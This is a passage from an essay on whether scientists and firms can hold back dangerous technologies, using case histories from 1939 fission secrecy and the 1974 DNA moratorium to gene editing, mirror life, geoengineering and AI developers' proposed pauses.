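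Undetected cheating is missing from the record too. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme for more than 14 years while party to the Biological Weapons Convention before a defector gave Western governments a detailed account of it. If a state cheated on a smaller scale and none of its scientists defected, it would look the same as a state that had complied.

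## Case histories of scientists and firms

Laboratories and companies outnumber states, and they often don't know who else is working on the same problem. But they depend on employers, journals, investors and courts, any of which can stop them more easily than anyone can stop a major power.

### The attempt to keep chain reactions secret

The physicist Leo Szilard, who had fled Nazi Germany, began looking in 1933 for a way to release the energy in atomic nuclei. He saw that a chain reaction could do it and might also make enormously powerful bombs. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another (Weart, 1976, *Scientists with a secret*). Leading British physicists found secrecy alien and thought his chain reaction unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms he then had in mind.

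In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that physicists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, a chain reaction was possible. He urged secrecy on Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, who replied "Nuts!" Fermi had fled Fascist Italy and had no wish to help Hitler, but he thought a chain reaction was less likely than Szilard did. Both wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought that meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for the worst.

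On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), whose team in Paris was also investigating whether splitting uranium releases neutrons. He warned of bombs and said a cable would follow if the New York physicists agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot, mentioning his own experiments but not secrecy. No cable came, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that neutrons are released.

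Columbia's physicists had found the same thing. Fermi opposed holding back their papers but accepted the majority's view, and the group asked *Physical Review* to delay printing. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard answered that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission released, which was the crucial number. He also thought silence would put pressure on Joliot, because the Americans could read French results while the French could not read American ones.

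On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled Paris with a plan. Scientists would still send papers to journals to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists promised support, as did a rival group in Washington. Niels Bohr doubted that the plan would work but went along with it. The editor of *Physical Review*, who handled nearly every important American physics paper, had also agreed. Only the French had not yet agreed, and in early April Joliot cabled that he would publish.

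Accounts differ on why Joliot did not join the pact. In his correspondence with Szilard, he accepted a pact in principle but wrote that it would have to cover every laboratory able to work on the question. He added that journals and newspapers had already explained how much energy was at stake, and that he had no other reasons. The official American history, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, attributes his refusal to a letter that an American group published before everyone had joined the pact. Joliot's colleagues later told Weart and others that the team also believed in open science, needed to be first in order to raise money for nuclear power, and doubted that everyone would honour a pact whose only known backers were two refugees.

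If Joliot's letter gives his real reasons, he was a conditional restrainer who thought there were too many other laboratories to rely on. He and Fermi both believed that physicists everywhere were racing to do this experiment, but only their two groups were. If Joliot thought that ten other laboratories could do the work and that each was 90% likely to keep silent, he would have put the chance of complete silence at 35%. With only one other laboratory, it would have been 90%. However, his colleagues' memories suggest that he might have published even if he had known that Fermi's group was the only other one.

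On 22 April the French published their estimate of three to four neutrons per split (the true figure is about 2.5). The estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn the government, and in Germany three physicists wrote to the authorities. Officially supported research programmes followed in both countries. German scientists had discovered fission themselves and might soon have measured the number anyway, so the pact would probably have delayed these programmes rather than prevented them.

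### Secrecy in 1940

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in France, Britain and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued for several months. Szilard held back one of his papers and suggested a fund to compensate young physicists for doing the same, since they would be giving up a chance to make their names. The fund would have been a side payment for restraint, but the government committee he approached did almost nothing.

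In the spring of 1940 Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he complied when a senior colleague at Columbia asked him too. German physicists later measured carbon's absorption incorrectly, so they turned to heavy water instead and never obtained enough of it.

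Secrecy became nearly complete that summer. Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, used his position on a national research committee to ask journal editors to send him all papers on fission. His committee approved harmless papers for publication and circulated the rest privately. He expected to publish those later with their original dates. Within a few weeks the committee controlled American publication on fission, without help from the government.

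Breit's plan was much like the one that failed in 1939, but when he proposed it, France was falling to the German army. Ernest Lawrence, who led the physicists at Berkeley, told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. Breit also had an official position, which Szilard had lacked, and he needed the consent of a few editors rather than every laboratory. The physicists were keeping the technology from Germany while they worked on it themselves, not agreeing to forgo it, and the United States went on to build the bomb.

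Secrecy also fails if one informed person decides to speak. In 1979 the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information.

### The moratorium on recombinant DNA

According to Time's *DOOMSDAY*, scientists did not try such self-policing again until 1974. Biologists had learned to join DNA from different species, and Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had combined the DNA of a monkey virus with bacterial genes. Some biologists feared that harmless bacteria could become poisonous, cause cancer or resist antibiotics.

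Scientists differed in how much risk they would accept. At a meeting in 1973, Francis Black of Yale argued that scientists who believed in their mission of controlling cancer should accept some danger, because precautions would take time and money. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes the speech.

In July 1974 Berg and colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to stop two kinds of experiment until an international conference could assess the danger. *Trust in Science* lists these as adding genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance to DNA that copies itself, and combining such DNA with DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists protested, but everyone observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer,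 1995) also calls it "universally observed". Berg and Singer had organised the conference themselves, and nobody inspected laboratories, so a secret breach is possible. But a biologist gained little from an experiment that could not be published, and anyone who broke the moratorium openly would have faced their colleagues and funders.

Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, gives several reasons why the moratorium on recombinant DNA research succeeded. The warning came from scientists who would themselves lose by stopping, which won public trust. They wanted the research to continue, did not want others to write the rules, and acted before opponents of the research had organised. Scientists also gave up little by obeying the moratorium, because it covered only some experiments and lasted seven months.

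The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments would have been much harder to keep for several years, because commercial interests were already present. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic methods in November 1974, in the middle of the moratorium. Herbert Boyer, who had signed the letter calling for the moratorium, helped found Genentech two years later.

The moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments ended by agreement, not because somebody broke it. About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and decided, over the objections of some well-known participants, that research should resume under strict guidelines. Governments adopted such guidelines and relaxed them as evidence accumulated, and by 1995 most of these experiments were unregulated. People who disagreed about the danger could accept the arrangement because the rules would change as scientists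 learned more. Finke found no comparable provision in the main arms treaties.

Scientists have since done hundreds of millions of these experiments without any documented harm to public health, so a secret breach of the moratorium would probably have done no damage. The moratorium therefore shows that a scientific community can stop for a while, but not that it can prevent a catastrophe. The scientists' pause also did not protect against governments. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) notes that the Biological Weapons Convention came into effect a month after the conference, and that the Soviet Union was by then secretly expanding its weapons programme.

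Berg doubts that the same approach would work for embryo research or inherited gene editing, where money is at stake and people's ethical views are nearly impossible to reconcile.

### Gene-edited babies

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls. He had used CRISPR, a tool for changing DNA at a chosen point, to try to make them resistant to HIV. Three years earlier, the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to create babies this way until the method was safe and had broad public support. He Jiankui had kept the work largely secret, so most of his colleagues learned of it too late to object.

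Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui for creating gene-edited babies, and China imprisoned him for three years. At the time, nobody could tell whether the editing had caused other mutations that the girls might pass on. Most scientists still think it is too early to try again, according to NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026). His punishment may have deterred imitators, but the poor case for taking the risk may also have deterred them.

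Several American firms now want to make heritable gene editing acceptable. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* reports that one of them, Manhattan Genomics, closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out. Cathy Tie, one of the founders, then started Origin Genomics, a New York firm that tests gene editors on stem cells from donated embryos. Preventive, a San Francisco firm, has raised $30 million from backers including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brian Armstrong of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, according to Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*.

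Both firms say they will be careful. Origin Genomics announced at its launch that it would only do research, and only in the United States under an independent ethics board. Preventive's founder has promised to publish its results, good or bad, before considering clinical trials. Creating a baby from an edited embryo is illegal in the United States, and Tie hopes Origin's data will persuade Congress to lift the ban. Unlike He, who broke the rule in secret, Tie is trying to change it openly.

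A change in one country's rules might be enough to undermine an agreement. Bibaleze relays reports that Preventive has considered doing early research in places with looser laws, possibly the United Arab Emirates. The bioethicist Alta Charo told NPR that she feared "genome-editing tourism", in which parents who can afford to travel could do whatever the most permissive country allows.

Some people who hope embryo editing will one day be used also have reason to restrain the firms. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge worries that Origin will rush, make a mistake and set back the whole field. This motive should last as long as researchers believe that editing will eventually be allowed if they wait. It does less to restrain investors who want a return sooner, or parents with few other options. Public opinion may not be much of a restraint either, since only about 6% of Americans surveyed by Immordino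 and colleagues wanted to ban the enhancement technologies they read about.

Restricting federal money has had limited success in preventing embryo research. Sandberg recounts that the United States has barred federal funding for research that harms human embryos since 1996, but private investors and individual states paid for work on embryonic stem cells instead.

### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and nearly all living things use the same form of each. Proteins, for example, consist almost entirely of left-handed building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Immune systems recognise molecules partly by their shape, so they might miss a mirror bacterium, as might the viruses and predators that normally keep bacteria in check.

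In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror organisms and published an accompanying 299-page technical report. Several of them had seen making these organisms as a long-term goal until their own analysis changed their minds, according to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*. They estimated that the technology was at least a decade away and would need major advances and heavy investment.

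By 2026 scientists were pushing to ban or heavily restrict research on creating mirror life, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). In July the research organisation RAND proposed a strategy to prevent anyone anywhere from creating it, and in September specialists met in Singapore to discuss the problem, according to the Russian-language news site KZ24. Proposals include refusing to fund the work and screening orders for the unusual materials it would require.

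The danger is uncertain because nobody has made a mirror organism. It would find fewer nutrients than an ordinary bacterium, and its reversed structure might make it worse at infecting cells. But scientists currently give up little by not making one, and no industry depends on it. The proposed limits would still allow research on individual mirror molecules, which could make longer-lasting drugs. That research offers most of the expected medical benefits.

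Restraint on mirror life would have to last much longer than the seven months of the DNA moratorium, and a single failure might be permanent if the organism spread. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, reports a possible way to detect mirror life. Detection could help contain an early leak but would help much less once the organism was widespread.

### Companies that want to cool the planet

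Solar geoengineering has moved from universities towards private companies. Harvard researchers planned to test calcium carbonate particles in the stratosphere but dropped the plan in 2021 after protests, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Start-up chce ochłodzić Ziemię*. Stardust Solutions, an Israeli-American firm founded in 2023, is developing silica particles, some with a calcium carbonate core. The firm has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers, according to Young (2026) in *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*.

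The protests stopped one university's test but did not end interest in the technology. Private investors are harder to shame than a university and may be less open. The climate scientist David Keith says secret designs and a profit motive conflict with the transparency this research needs, according to Último Segundo's *Empresa quer resfriar a Terra usando casca de ovo* (2026). He also thinks Stardust greatly exaggerates when it claims its particles are less risky than sulphur.

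Stardust could not cool the planet alone. It estimates that half a degree of cooling would take about a million tons of particles and $10 billion a year, and all the money it has raised would cover less than three days of that. As of September 2026 it had done only laboratory tests, according to La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global*. A smaller American company, Make Sunsets, already releases sulphur dioxide from weather balloons and sells "cooling credits" to fund the releases. Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026) compares Make Sunsets to climate activism crossed with a garage startup.

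The greater danger is that a company could make it easier for an eager government to act as the free driver, by selling it particles and aircraft that it would have needed years to develop. A firm that depends on sales would also have reason to persuade hesitant governments that they need its product. However, Kushnir (2026) argues in *Decision-Making on Sunlight Reflection Technology Needs Measurement* that engineered particles can help build the measuring tools that any decision would require.

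### Pauses and alleged pacts among AI developers

An agreement between companies to hold back a product may be illegal, because competition law protects customers from rivals who agree to limit what they sell. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption from competition law for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for an exemption.

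A firm that publicly supports a slowdown commits itself to almost nothing. An effective pact would have to specify which systems the firms would not build, for how long, and how they would check on one another. But those details would also make the pact look more like an agreement that competition law forbids. The biologists of 1974 did not face this problem because they were not selling anything. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the competition experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. A government could also impose a limit itself, so that the companies would not need to agree on one.

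A government did ask for a pause that autumn, but only on research into weaknesses in cryptography, the methods that keep digital messages and payments secure. OpenAI and Anthropic had told US officials about weaknesses they had found. In early December The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked both companies to pause this research. Any further work would go to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

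The companies replied on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) but did not announce a pause. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, 2026). She argues that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Her argument is supported by the American export controls on strong encryption, which Sandberg notes largely failed in the 1990s because people could copy the code so easily.

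The carbon measurement of 1940 supports the opposite conclusion. German physicists were able to repeat it, but they made a mistake, and they didn't correct it because the Americans kept their own result secret. But nobody could have counted on that mistake. A pause in cryptography would also do harm that secrecy about carbon did not, because engineers need to know which codes are weak before they can replace them. The case for a pause is therefore strongest if the two companies are well ahead of everyone else and can privately warn the people who maintain the vulnerable systems.

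### When a norm survives a dissenter

Three more cases suggest that people can leave large gains untouched for a long time. Korzekwa (2023), in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, summarises case studies by Jeffrey Heninger for AI Impacts, a research group:

- Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year at a cost of $1–10 billion, yet opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented most research.
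- Safety rules have made nuclear power plants about ten times as expensive to build in the United States, and Italy has banned them.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers might have brought COVID vaccines into use more than a month sooner, but nobody ran such a trial until several vaccines had approval.

Korzekwa thinks social norms are especially powerful when they support enforceable rules. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would risk its standing in medicine, and perhaps its survival. Regulators also have reason to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

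These cases are weaker evidence that people resist temptation than the sums suggest. The benefits of cleaner air or an earlier vaccine go mostly to the public, and Korzekwa's main reason for caution is that it is unclear who could have captured them. A company that expects to profit from AI or embryo editing faces a more direct temptation.

The cases in this section differ in how much a dissenter needs and in what one success would do:

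| Case | What a dissenter needs | Would others notice in time? | Effect of one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing on fission in 1939 | Results and a willing journal | No | Everyone learns the result for good |
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | A skilled laboratory | Probably only on publication | Feared to be severe, but apparently harmless |
| Gene-edited babies | Editing skill and fertility doctors | Not in 2018 | Lasting for the children and their descendants |
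| Mirror life | Years of costly research | Probably, while it remains so difficult | Possibly worldwide and permanent |
| Solar geoengineering | About $10 billion a year | Yes | Fades in about a year |
| AI research on cryptography | An advanced AI model | Not necessarily | Others may learn how to break a code |

A norm against using a technology is best protected when the technology is both expensive and hard to hide. A government that began geoengineering would need to keep aircraft flying for years, which would give others time to object. Stopping early would do little harm, though stopping after decades could cause sudden warming. He Jiankui, who created the first gene-edited babies, needed much less money and could hide his work.

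Institutions can make up for some lack of visibility. Sandberg finds that bans affect research and business more than they affect technologies, because researchers usually work openly and want funding and prestige, while firms avoid legal trouble. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, points out that doctors kept abusing research subjects even after the Nuremberg trials, and that systematic prevention began only when institutions started to oversee research. The physicists of 1940 and the biologists of 1974 restrained themselves without such oversight, but the physicists did so in wartime and the biologists did so only briefly.

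A norm that depends on a small scientific community may survive a rogue member but not a respected one who argues openly against it. In 2006 Paul Crutzen, an eminent climate scientist, broke the taboo on geoengineering research with a widely cited paper. According to Korzekwa, the number of papers on the subject rose more than twentyfold within two years. He Jiankui had no such authority, and his colleagues' condemnation reinforced the norm he had broken.

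Even a norm that nearly everyone follows may not be enough if a single developer's success cannot be undone. Korzekwa warns that one powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case a norm as strong as the one against nuclear power would still fail, since that norm has stopped many plants but not all. Mirror life poses the same problem. Restraint there is most likely to hold while the work still requires large grants and specialist suppliers, because a few institutions can refuse to fund or supply it.
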